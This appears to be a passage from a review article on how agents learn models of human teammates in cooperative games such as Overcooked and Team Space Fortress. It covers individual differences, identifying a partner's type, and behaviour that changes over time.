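# Learning models of human teammates when behaviour changes, varies and is costly to record

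## What does an agent have to learn about a human teammate?

Human-agent teaming is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies people and computer programs working on a shared task. The program, called the agent, may control a robot arm, a vehicle or a video game character. The agent and the person each choose their own actions, and the result depends on both. An agent that cannot predict its partner's actions may reach for the same tool or wait for help that never comes. It therefore needs a model of the person. This model is a rule, written by a programmer or learned from recordings, that gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

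Much of the research uses small cooperative video games, which provide an exact score and a complete record of every move. Two of these games, Overcooked and Team Space Fortress, differ considerably in pace and in how precisely a player has to steer.

### Overcooked and Team Space Fortress

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial game in which cooks share a kitchen. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", which does whatever the tile in front of them allows. The difficulty comes from the kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that players collide. In Coordination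 Ring they have to get past each other between opposite corners, and in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages each player is closer to a different part of the job, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

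Team Space Fortress is a faster game, which Li, Ni and colleagues adapted from Space Fortress, a game with a long history in psychological research (*Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*). Two spaceships face a rotating fortress behind a shield, and the back of the shield opens only while the fortress is firing. So one player, the bait, flies into a hexagonal zone around the fortress to draw its fire, while the other, the shooter, attacks through the opening. A ship that hits a missile, the fortress or the edge of the field dies, and the team's score is the number of fortresses it destroys in a one-minute game. On each frame a player chooses whether to turn left, turn right or hold course, whether to thrust, and whether to fire. The game runs at 30 frames a second, or about 1,800 frames a game, according to *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*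 (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2021).

### Policies, best responses and strangers

Both games can be modelled as two-player cooperative Markov games. Such a game has a set of states $s$; in Overcooked, a state describes where both cooks stand, what they hold and what is in each pot. When the agent takes action $a$ and the human takes action $h$, the pair $(a, h)$ is the joint action, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a, h)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. Both players receive the same reward $R(s, a, h)$. The definition also specifies how games start and the number of steps $H$ they last. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and joint action.

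A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the human follows $\pi_H$, the team can expect a total reward of

$$J(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, h_t)\right].$$

The agent's best response to $\pi_H$ is the policy $\pi_A$ that makes this number as large as possible while $\pi_H$ stays as it is.

Many games have several good solutions that fail when the players follow different ones. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) defines a convention as a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Two conventions are incompatible when one player's policy from the first fails with the other player's policy from the second, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

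Conventions cause trouble for self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Because one program controls and improves both players, they always settle on the same convention, even if it is an odd one. In Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards but their own, agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues cite this as a signal no human would immediately understand.

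*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers, without talking, and earn a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they earn 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, both should pull it because it is the only one that stands out, and guessing among the other nine earns only about 0.11 on average. Agents trained by self-play instead settle on one of the full-point levers, so they score 1.0 with themselves but fail with agents from other training runs.

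A person who meets an agent for the first time is a stranger to it. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set researchers the challenge of building an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met, and called this ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) spells out the assumptions. The agent has had no chance to agree on roles or signals beforehand, it cannot change how its teammates behave or learn, and all the teammates share a goal, though some may also have private goals.

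Zero-shot coordination is the stricter case in which the agent must do well from the first game, with no practice together. In Hu and colleagues' original version, the partners had also prepared to meet strangers. That assumption fits cars from two manufacturers better than a member of the public, and researchers have since used the term more loosely. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) sets out a protocol that pairs an agent with copies of itself, then with agents from separate runs of the same training method (cross-play), and then with human proxies (models learned from recordings of people) or, when available, real people.

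### Fit a model, then train against it

Hu and colleagues point out that if designers could predict exactly how a person would act in every situation, coordinating with that person would reduce to learning a best response. The usual method applies this idea directly, in two steps.

In the first, researchers record people at the task, often playing with each other, and cut the recordings into pairs of a state and the action the person took there. Behaviour cloning then trains a model $\hat\pi_H$, usually a neural network, to predict the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. Over $N$ recorded pairs, training reduces the loss

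$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_H(h_n \mid s_n),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to what people did.

In the second step the model takes the human's seat. Its choices become part of the rules by which the environment changes:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{h} \hat\pi_H(h \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, h).$$

The agent can now treat the human model $\hat\pi_H$ as part of the kitchen environment, including any onions it moves. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, can then search for a best response to $\hat\pi_H$. Carroll and colleagues used this approach, and got their best policies by starting the agent in self-play and gradually shifting it to play with the human model.

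Ni and colleagues object that methods built on a human model assume that people act optimally for some unknown reward, that they are all of one type, and that they do not change. The first objection does not apply to behaviour cloning, which reproduces people's mistakes along with their good moves. The other two apply to any model whose only input is the current state.

### Why a wrong prediction costs more in cooperation

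Self-play produced champions at Go without any model of human play. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why a cooperative agent would need one. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, and then the human does.

The first tree is a competitive game in which the human wants the agent's score to be low. The agent assumes the human will play perfectly and goes right, where a perfect opponent would limit it to 3. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the second tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left, because a perfect partner would then choose the branch worth 8. The human makes a mistake again, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

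In the competitive game, then, the agent could get no less than 3, because it had already allowed for the most damaging reply. In the cooperative game it could get no more than 8, and any reply other than the one it predicted could only lower that result.

Similarly, suppose that in the kitchen a cooked soup is waiting near the human and another pot still needs an onion. The efficient plan is for the human to add the onion while the agent fetches a dish and delivers the soup, but the human has started towards the dishes. An agent that assumes its partner is efficient will keep heading for its own dish dispenser, and neither of them will add the onion.

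The contrast has a limit, because a poker program that gives up worst-case play to exploit a supposed weakness in its opponent can also lose by predicting wrongly. But it can fall back on a safe policy whose guarantee requires no knowledge of the opponent. The equivalent policy in a cooperative task often guarantees very little. In Forced Coordination, it guarantees nothing, since no cook can serve a soup alone. When Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with real people, those trained against a human model did better overall than those trained through self-play.

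The agent only has to learn accurately the features of $\pi_H$ that change its best response, though it seldom knows in advance which ones they are. For example, if two onion dispensers are equally close to the pot and out of the agent's way, its best response is the same whichever one the human uses.

### What P(action | state) leaves out

Li and colleagues list four obstacles to learning such a model: people differ from one another, their behaviour is inconsistent, it changes over time (nonstationarity), and learning takes a large number of examples when states and actions are many or continuous. The first two are both forms of variation, so the list can be grouped into three obstacles: variation, change and a shortage of recordings.

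A cloned model has the form P(action | state). A person's actual policy depends on more than that, and a fuller expression for it is

$$\pi_H(h \mid s, i, t, z),$$

where $i$ is the person, $t$ is the time (how many games they have played, say), and $z$ is whatever else affects the choice but does not appear in the model's description of the state. Li and colleagues give goals, trust and attention as examples of such hidden factors. A model trained on everyone's recordings together can at best learn an average,

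$$\hat\pi_H(h \mid s) \approx \sum_{i,t,z} P(i,t,z \mid s)\; \pi_H(h \mid s,i,t,z),$$

in which each person, moment and hidden condition counts in proportion to how often it turned up in that state.

Dependence on $i$ is individual difference. Dependence on $z$ appears as inconsistency, because the same person acts differently in situations the model cannot distinguish. People often confuse the two, and the average hides which one is present. Suppose that half of all recorded trips in Coordination Ring go clockwise. Half the players may always go clockwise and the other half never, or every player may choose a direction afresh on each trip. The cloned model gives clockwise a probability of 0.5 in both cases, which is correct for every player in the second case but for none in the first.

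Over ten trips with someone from the first group, an agent that guesses on the first trip and then goes whichever way the person last went will clash 0.5 times on average, and only on the first trip. With someone from the second group, it will clash five times on average. Working out who the partner is helps with differences between people but not with one person's inconsistency, unless somebody finds the $z$ that decided each trip.

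Distinguishing differences between people from inconsistency within one person requires repeated recordings of the same person in the same state. Even then, the answer depends on what the model takes as input. If players who seem inconsistent in fact go clockwise whenever they are carrying a dish, adding the dish to the state description removes the apparent inconsistency. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) separates variation between users from variation within one user over time, but acknowledges that the line "is not always clear".

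Hidden factors also cause problems in the second step of the method. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (2023) shows that when the human policy depends on $z$ and the human is part of the environment, the environment's dynamics also depend on $z$. The agent can then take the same action in the same state and get systematically different results for a reason it cannot observe, while its learning algorithm assumes that the state contains all the relevant information.

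A human policy that depends on $t$ is nonstationary. A model fitted to beginners will mispredict the same people an hour later. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled the human policy as stationary although real players learn as they go. The agent causes part of the change, since people adjust to whoever they are playing with. Biswas and colleagues warn that an agent that treats its partner's behaviour as fixed may cause further shifts in that behaviour, so that the pair drifts or oscillates without settling on a convention.

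The remaining obstacle is that recorded games cover only a small part of what can happen. Turning, thrusting and firing in Team Space Fortress combine into only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible actions per frame, which is manageable. But positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so hardly any state recurs exactly, and the model has to guess from similar ones. The 1,800 frames of one game also cover just one minute of one person's play, and each frame is nearly identical to the one before. *Moving Out* (2025), a test of physical collaboration with continuous states and actions, likewise notes that its recordings capture a finite set of behaviours out of a very wide range.

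Scarce data also makes it hard to overcome the other two obstacles in the obvious way, which is to let the model take account of the person and the time. If a data set covers 40 people and contains 100 visits to a given state, splitting those visits by person and by five stages of experience gives 200 cells, with an average of half a visit in each.

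## How much do people differ, and can an agent tell which kind of partner it has?

A model fitted to everyone's recordings may not behave like any individual player. Suppose half the players in Coordination Ring always go clockwise and the other half never do. Every real player then goes the same way on all ten trips, but the cloned model, which picks a direction at random each trip, does so in only one run out of 512. An agent that trains with this model will hardly ever meet a partner like the people it will work with, so training doesn't reward it for remembering which way its partner went last time.

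How much harm this does depends on how much people differ, and on whether the differences change what a partner should do. In Team Space Fortress, the differences do seem to change this. Li and colleagues put two human baits and two human shooters in a squad and swapped the pairings halfway through, so that each person played with two partners. In some squads good players made good pairs, while in others the score also depended on who played with whom. In *Team Synchronization and Individual Contributions in Coop-Space Fortress*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2020) measured how closely two partners' movements followed each other in time, and found that the effect of this synchronisation on the score varied with individual differences.

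### What chess records show about individuals

Online chess sites hold far longer records of individual people's choices than any team game does. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of typical players at a given rating. They made a personal model for each of 400 players by training Maia further on that player's games. The personal models predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general model. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0%. For players with only 1,000 games, it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the network fitted quirks of the small sample. Personal training began to improve accuracy at about 5,000 games per player.

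The same models identify players much more reliably than they predict moves. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could tell who had played them 98% of the time by checking which personal model predicted the moves best. Even a small advantage per move can be enough, because it adds up over many games. For example, assume that a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's, and that each prediction succeeds or fails independently. In one game of 40 moves, the right model leads a wrong one by two correct predictions on average, while chance typically shifts the difference by four or five. Over 100 games, the average lead grows to 200, but the chance variation grows only to about 45. With only ten games, and with the first 30 moves of each left out (counting both players' moves), the success rate was 11%.

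Few people have thousands of recorded games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) built a useful personal model from 20. Its system, Maia4All, first learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of many players with long records, who serve as prototypes. A second network then estimates from a newcomer's 20 games which prototypes the newcomer most resembles. The newcomer's embedding starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings, and further training adjusts only that embedding. Accuracy rose from about 51.4% to 53.2%. Starting instead from the typical player of the same rating gave 52.5%, so matching the newcomer to particular players helped more than matching by skill alone.

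In the board game Go, *Matilda* (2026) reports that personal embeddings changed the prediction of professionals' moves by no more than 0.12%. This result is weak because each professional had only three training games. But the embeddings did not improve predictions for amateurs with several times as many games either, and the amateurs' style was not measurably separate from their strength.

Part of the difficulty may come from how models are scored. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) argues that move accuracy penalises natural human variation. If a player opens one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, even a model with exactly those probabilities cannot get more than 60% of the openings right.

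A model of a teammate also has to stay accurate when that person plays with new partners. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight elite chess players. It trained a model of each player only on games against people outside the group, had the models play each other, and compared the results with 1,609 real games among the eight. One method of personalising the models did more to bring the mix of wins, draws and losses closer to the real one, while another did more for the choice of openings. With the second method, the correct assignment of models to players matched the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. So some individual habits carry over to new opponents.

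But people can change their habits when their partner is artificial rather than human. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round, although both do better if both cooperate. When participants could exchange messages repeatedly, an estimated 40% of those with a human partner played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and 15% cooperated unconditionally. With an AI partner, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally and tit-for-tat disappeared. An agent designer who counts types in recordings of human pairs may therefore get the proportions wrong for people paired with an agent.

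### One policy for everyone or one for each type

An agent can respond to differences between people with a single policy that works tolerably with all of them, or it can work out which type of partner it has and play the best response to that type. Suppose type $k$ follows policy $\pi_k$ and makes up a share $p_k$ of the population. With $J$ again standing for the expected team reward, the best that each approach can achieve is

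$$V_{\text{robust}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_k p_k\, J(\pi, \pi_k), \qquad V_{\text{type}} = \sum_k p_k \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

Knowing its partner's type can never lower the best performance an agent can achieve, because the agent can ignore the type. The improvement from knowing it is the most that identification could add if it were instant and free of mistakes. The reasons to prefer a robust policy are that identification takes time in practice, that an agent that identifies its partner wrongly may do worse than one that never tried, and that a person may fit none of the types.

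The case for types is strongest when partners follow incompatible conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and shows Bob a letter from A to D. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for guessing wrong, and gets 0 for passing. He then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code for choosing letters. If all codes are equally likely, a Bob who remembers nothing loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass and end with 0. A Bob who remembers what each letter meant can expect about 13 points if each number has its own letter.

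A single policy could keep such notes, but training may not produce one that does. In simulations with few Alices, one agent trained with all of them did about as well as a method that chose among specialists. As the number of Alices grew, the single agent settled into a fixed routine that took little account of its partner, and it did worse than the other method.

Zhang and colleagues found that a single agent in Overcooked learned to tell its partners apart, at least by skill. They could tell from the agent's internal activity whether its partner came from an early or late stage of training, and the agent behaved differently with each. In Cramped Room, it tended to move out of the way of a poorly trained partner. In Coordination Ring, when the top pot held two onions and the right pot held one, it preferred to add its own onion to the right pot if its partner was well trained, because such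 a partner could be expected to bring another.

### The Team Space Fortress library

Li and colleagues chose types and built a library of them by hand, with 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies. Nine baits and three shooters learned by reinforcement learning, and the researchers varied the rewards and settings to produce different styles. Most of these baits earned a reward for staying alive in the zone around the fortress. Four shooters follow a written rule to stay on the opposite side of the fortress from the bait and fire when they can. The remaining four baits and four shooters learned partly from recordings of people in pilot games and partly from a reward for the task. The researchers added the task reward because poor demonstrations can hold learning back.

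The researchers then paired every bait with every shooter and recorded how many fortresses they destroyed per minute. They call the result a self-play table, although the two players in each pair follow different policies. They published the scores for seven baits and seven shooters, of which these are a part:

| Bait | With S2 | With S4 | With S9 | With S11 | Average over seven shooters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
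| B3 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| B6 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| B8 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| B11 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

A policy's complement is the partner with which it scores highest. Among the published baits, S4's complement is B3 and S11's is B11.

To match a person to the library, the agent keeps a sliding window of the person's last $T$ frames. It never has to know the person's policy. For each library policy $\pi_C$ in the person's role, it calculates

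$$\text{similarity}(C) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_C(h_t \mid s_t),$$

where $h_t$ is what the person did in state $s_t$. This is the behaviour cloning loss with its sign reversed, and values closer to zero mean a closer match. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes. Suppose one policy gave a probability of 0.5 to each of four actions the person took, and another gave 0.9 to three of them and 0.01 to the fourth. The first scores −0.69 and the second −1.23, even though the second predicted three actions out of four almost perfectly. The agent picks the policy with the highest similarity, looks up its complement in the table, and plays that.

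Lewis, Sycara and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Task Relevant Human Behavior Using a Model Free Metric* why they compare people with policies that all perform the task. When a person and a robot are loading a truck, the robot should fetch boxes too if the person is carrying them to a staging area, but pass boxes up if the person is standing in the truck. A lunch break resembles neither plan, so it should lower the similarity to both by roughly the same amount and leave the robot's choice unchanged. That expectation is reasonable, but it would fail if one of the policies included more standing still than the others.

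Multiplied by $T$, the similarity measure is the logarithm of the probability that type $C$ would have taken exactly the actions in the window. By Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each type as evidence comes in, the most similar type is therefore also the most probable if all types were equally likely beforehand. Li and colleagues start from equal probabilities every time instead of carrying beliefs forward. This protects the agent from a bad first guess, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will settle on the right type. The method also ignores how close the second most similar type was, which can matter a good deal when a wrong match has serious consequences.

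### Two experiments with people

In the first experiment, Li and colleagues recruited 104 people online, assigned each the role of bait or shooter, and had them play three one-minute games with each of five agents that did not adapt. This produced 54 valid sessions, 25 with human shooters and 29 with human baits. For each pairing, the researchers measured how closely the person's play resembled the library policy that did best with that agent. Teams tended to score higher when the resemblance was closer, with correlations of 0.636 for human baits and 0.834 for human shooters. Resemblance accounted for about 40% of the variation in score for baits and about 70% for shooters (the squared correlations).

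These strong correlations support the idea that scores between agents are informative about teams with people, but they do not establish that better matching caused the better scores. The best partner for an agent is usually a capable policy, so a skilled person tends to resemble it and also destroys more fortresses for reasons that have little to do with the match. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, warns of a related problem, which is that a low team score may mean that the agent coordinates badly or only that its partner is weak.

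An earlier pilot by Ni and colleagues tested adaptation directly, with a smaller library and windows of 150, 400 or 800 frames. The adaptive agents scored slightly higher than the two best fixed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adaptive agents with longer windows tended to score higher.

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited 134 people and kept 71 valid sessions. Each participant was in one of three groups and played 15 games, with the first five treated as practice. In the adaptive group, the agent matched the person's play in the last game to a policy in the library and used that policy's complement in the next game. In the random group, the agent drew a new policy for every game. In the fixed group, it drew one at random at the start and kept it.

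With the 42 human shooters, the adaptive agent scored 42.3% higher than the random one but did not reliably beat the fixed one over the ten games that counted (p = .122). It was ahead of both in games 6 to 8, but the fixed agent then caught up. The researchers compared separate periods only after finding that the gap between agents changed over time, so the early advantage needs confirmation. With the 29 human baits, the three agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = .520).

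Li and colleagues suggest that the failure with human baits may have occurred because people played the role too similarly for types to help, or because the library represented them badly. The agent matched most human baits to B8 and so chose the same shooter policy 90% of the time. B8 is the second-weakest bait in the published table, so a good score was unlikely whatever the shooter did.

Human shooters were more varied, with three or four common types, but the agent matched them to S11, the second-weakest shooter, 17% of the time and never to either of the two best. Lewis and colleagues think this explains why the adaptive agent lost its lead. Pairing a poor strategy with its best complement still produces a poor team, while some people in the fixed group were learning to play with a bait that suited better strategies. How people adjust to an agent also complicates the comparison with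 the random group. Those participants had a new partner every game and little chance to get used to any of them, so the 42.3% reflects a steadier partner as well as a better-chosen one.

### How much identification could have gained

The fixed group drew its policy at random, so the experiment did not test identification against the strongest alternative, a single policy chosen because it works well with everyone. The published table gives some idea of how that comparison might turn out.

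Suppose half of all human shooters play like S4 and half like S11. If the agent always plays B6, the team destroys an average of (7.9 + 3.5) / 2 = 5.7 fortresses per game. If it always plays B3, the average is 5.0, even though B3 is the best partner for S4. If it identifies each shooter correctly and plays B3 with those like S4 and B11 with those like S11, the average is (8.1 + 3.6) / 2 = 5.85. Perfect identification therefore adds 0.15 fortresses per game, or less than 3%, compared with always playing B6.

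Mistakes cost far more. An agent that confuses the two types plays B11 with S4 and B3 with S11, and averages 3.8. If it is right about either type with probability $q$, it beats B6 only when

$$5.85q + 3.8(1-q) > 5.7,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 93%.

The Team Space Fortress agent always plays the complement of the single closest match, however narrow the margin. A more careful agent would account for its uncertainty. B6 has the highest expected score for any probability between about 4% and 89% that the partner is S4, so such an agent should start with B6 and switch only when the evidence is strong.

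The pattern for S4 and S11 also holds across all seven published shooters. If all seven are equally common, a bait chosen at random averages 4.9, B6 averages 5.86, and the best bait for each shooter averages 6.04. Most of the possible improvement over random choice comes from avoiding the weak baits, which requires no knowledge of the partner.

Knowing the partner's type looks more valuable when the agent plays the shooter. The best single shooter, S2, averages 6.14 across the seven types of bait, while using the best shooter for each type averages 6.73. Yet when agents played this role with people, adapting made no difference. The calculation assumes that all seven types are equally common, but nearly all the people who played were matched to one type, so an agent could choose the best response to that type in advance.

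The table is a limited guide because it records agents playing with other agents, which do not adjust to a partner as people do, and it leaves out ten of the library's policies. Its method also requires clearly separate roles, and each added role multiplies the number of combinations. Two roles with 13 and 11 policies need 143 pairings, and a third role with 12 policies would raise that to 1,716.

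### Types and skills learned from play

A library covers only the kinds of people its designers anticipated, so newer methods let a program form the types. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues train a varied pool of simulated Overcooked players in pairs, then swap partners between pairs. They count two pairs as similar if the swapped teams score nearly as much as the original ones, and they group similar pairs into clusters. The agent learns one policy for each cluster. This definition of a type is sensible because it ignores differences in style that do not affect the partner. The method beat a single policy for everyone in Overcooked, though only with simulated partners.

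*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) forms clusters from recorded play instead. A neural network compresses a stretch of a player's behaviour into a few numbers that help it predict the player's next actions, and the program groups players whose numbers are close. During a game, the agent compares each cluster's predictions with what its partner does and shifts its belief towards the clusters that predict best. It can also track a partner who changes strategy partway through. The agent scored higher than existing methods in a more demanding version of Overcooked, including with human partners in an online study.

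It is also possible to learn a set of responses without naming any types. In Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, the agent has two levels. The upper level watches the game and chooses one of five or six "skills", and the lower level chooses the movements. Left to the game's reward alone, such agents often end up with several skills that do the same thing. The method, called IAD, therefore pays the lower level a bonus for making the skills distinct. For skill $m$ in state $s$, the bonus is

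$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, m)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\bar\pi$ averages the action probabilities over all the skills, weighted by how likely the upper level is to choose each. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if every skill acts alike. The weight of the bonus falls from 1.0 to 0.05 during training, so that the task reward comes to dominate.

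Ahmad and colleagues trained the agent with 16 simulated partners of different styles, including some saved early in training so that they played badly. They tested it with a separate set of partners made in the same way, and then with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the agent averaged 97 points with the proxy, compared with 79 for a single policy trained with the same 16 partners and 78 for HiPT, an older two-level method. In separate demonstration games in the same kitchen, people sometimes moved clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise, and the agent changed its movements to suit them.

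Twenty-four people then played with both IAD and HiPT. They scored higher on average with IAD in all five kitchens, for example 118 compared with 80 in Cramped Room and 60 compared with 46 in Coordination Ring. Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but their averages imply 30% to 75%. They left the single policy out of the human study to keep the sessions short, even though it had beaten HiPT in every kitchen when paired with the human proxy. It is therefore still unknown whether people do better with switchable skills than with one robust policy.

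A type can also be a number that the agent estimates while working with a partner. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) had people steer a simulated robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery patches. The robot could interrupt a move or override it, and people could accept this or insist. After every response, the robot revised its estimate of how likely that person was to comply. In the simplest version of such an estimate, a robot starts by treating all compliance rates as equally likely. If a person then complies three times out of four, the estimated probability that they will comply next time is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%.

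In a study with 25 valid participants, teams with this robot scored significantly higher than teams with a robot that followed fixed rules for when to step in. This robot also planned further ahead, which may account for some of the gain, but in simulation the same kind of planner did worse without a model of the person. In an earlier study with the fixed rules, Natarajan and colleagues found that teams scored highest when the robot simply took control, but most participants ranked that robot last and preferred one that interrupted them and explained why.

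## How does a person's behaviour change over time, and how can a model keep up?

Matching a person to a type helps only while they keep to it, and people change even when the agent doesn't. Beginners improve over hours of practice. A cook who has filled one pot turns to the dishes within seconds, and anyone may get tired or lose concentration partway through a game. These changes would happen with any partner, but people also adjust to the particular agent they are playing with.

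Mirsky and colleagues list adapting to change as one of four things an agent has to do in ad hoc teamwork, along with representing what it knows about the task, modelling its teammates and choosing actions. An agent can allow for a teammate's slow improvement by updating its model between sessions, but it has to notice a teammate's new subgoal within a few steps.

### Plateaus, dips and leaps

Psychologists use the original single-player Space Fortress to study how people learn a complicated skill. *Looking behind the score* describes three-minute games in which the player uses a joystick to turn and accelerate a frictionless ship. About once a second, the player gains 7 points if the ship is inside a hexagon around the fortress and loses 7 if it is outside.

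*SpotLight on Dynamics of Individual Learning* followed nine people through 31 hours each of this game, using 40 scores and measures of their play. Both the best and worst players had plateaus, where their performance levelled off, as well as dips and sudden leaps. In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2017) interpret a dip as a period when someone is inventing and testing a new method, and a leap as the point when a new method succeeds. For example, a player whose new way of flying keeps them outside the hexagon for 30 more seconds of each game gives up 420 points, even if the method later turns out to be better. The players in *SpotLight on Dynamics of Individual Learning* often insisted on keeping their existing strengths while working on something new, which sometimes left a player stuck on a plateau below what was possible.

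Textbook learning curves are smooth and often follow a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* argues that progress in Space Fortress instead tends to come from discovering and practising a variety of methods. Averaging scores across players can hide this. Suppose every player's score jumps once, from 1,000 points to 2,000, and the jumps are spread evenly over 30 hours. The group's average then rises steadily by about 33 points an hour and reaches 1,500 after 15 hours, although no player improves gradually or ever scores 1,500.

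A human model with a single "skill" setting that rises smoothly with practice would therefore misrepresent all of these players. During a dip, an agent that adapts quickly may adjust to a habit that the person is about to drop. It may also mistake the dip for a lack of ability and take over work that the person is just learning to do. Scores alone won't show every change, since someone can switch to a method that is no better or worse but needs a different response from a partner.

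Most experiments with agents are too short to show much change in a person's behaviour. The people who tested the adaptive agent in Team Space Fortress played for less than 1% of the time that each of the nine players spent on the original game.

### What happens when the model stays the same

For example, an agent might train with a model of beginners who rarely deliver a finished soup. Its best response is to make every delivery itself. If the person later learns to deliver, both go for the dishes and nobody fetches onions. The agent also has little experience of the situations that skilled play leads to, such as two soups being ready at once, so it may choose poorly in them.

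*Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Overcooked. An agent trained with a cloned human model had picked up a dish to serve a soup that was nearly ready, but its human partner collected the soup first. The agent kept holding the empty dish. An agent designed for partners whose behaviour changes put its dish down and went back to loading onions.

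### How much of the past should count?

Repeatedly refitting the model to the person's latest decisions can help it keep up, but a fit based on only a few decisions is unreliable, and adding earlier ones brings in out-of-date behaviour.

Take a cook who can go left or right around a counter. The chance of going left is near one half and drifts in one direction by 0.01 with each decision. The agent estimates this chance as the share of left turns in the last $n$ decisions. Random variation in a sample of that size adds about $0.25/n$ to the expected squared error. The decisions in the sample are also about $n/2$ decisions old on average, and the true chance has moved by about $0.005n$ since then. Together these give

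$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{0.25}{n} + (0.005n)^2.$$

The total is smallest near $n = 17$, where the typical error (the square root of the total) is about 0.15. The typical error is about 0.25 with a window of 4 decisions and about 0.26 with a window of 50. So even the best window can't reliably distinguish a person who goes left 50% of the time from one who goes left 65% of the time.

If the drift is ten times slower, the best window grows to about 79 decisions, but the typical error falls only by about half, to 0.07. The error is much larger in rare situations. If the cook comes to this counter only once in every ten decisions, the chance moves by 0.1 between visits, so the best window is about 4 visits and the typical error is about 0.32.

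The best window also depends on the kind of change. If each step of 0.01 is equally likely to go up or down, the steps partly cancel out, so old decisions stay useful for longer. The best window is then about 87 decisions, with a typical error of 0.08. A designer therefore needs some idea of how people change, as well as how fast, to choose a window. When the drift is steady, the agent could do better by fitting a trend and projecting it forward.

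### Detecting a switch

Sudden changes need a different approach, because the old evidence is valid until the switch and misleading afterwards. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to every action since the start of a game can take a long time to recover. Suppose the odds between two types, A and B, start even, and each action is nine times as likely under the type the partner is following as under the other. After 30 actions of type A, the odds in favour of A are $9^{30}$ to 1. If the partner then switches to B, it takes another 30 actions just to bring the odds back to even. The sliding window in Team Space Fortress avoids this by discarding older frames, but it does so whether or not the person has changed.

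In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) try to find the change point, when a teammate switches behaviour, so that the agent can discard only the observations from before it. They test this in a grid game where two predators have to capture the same stationary prey. A predator that starts a capture can't move again, so if the two choose different prey, the game is lost. The teammate's type is the prey it is chasing, and it may switch to another during the game. The teammate also moves somewhat at random. When all five ordinary moves are available, the published formula gives the most direct one a probability of only about 59%.

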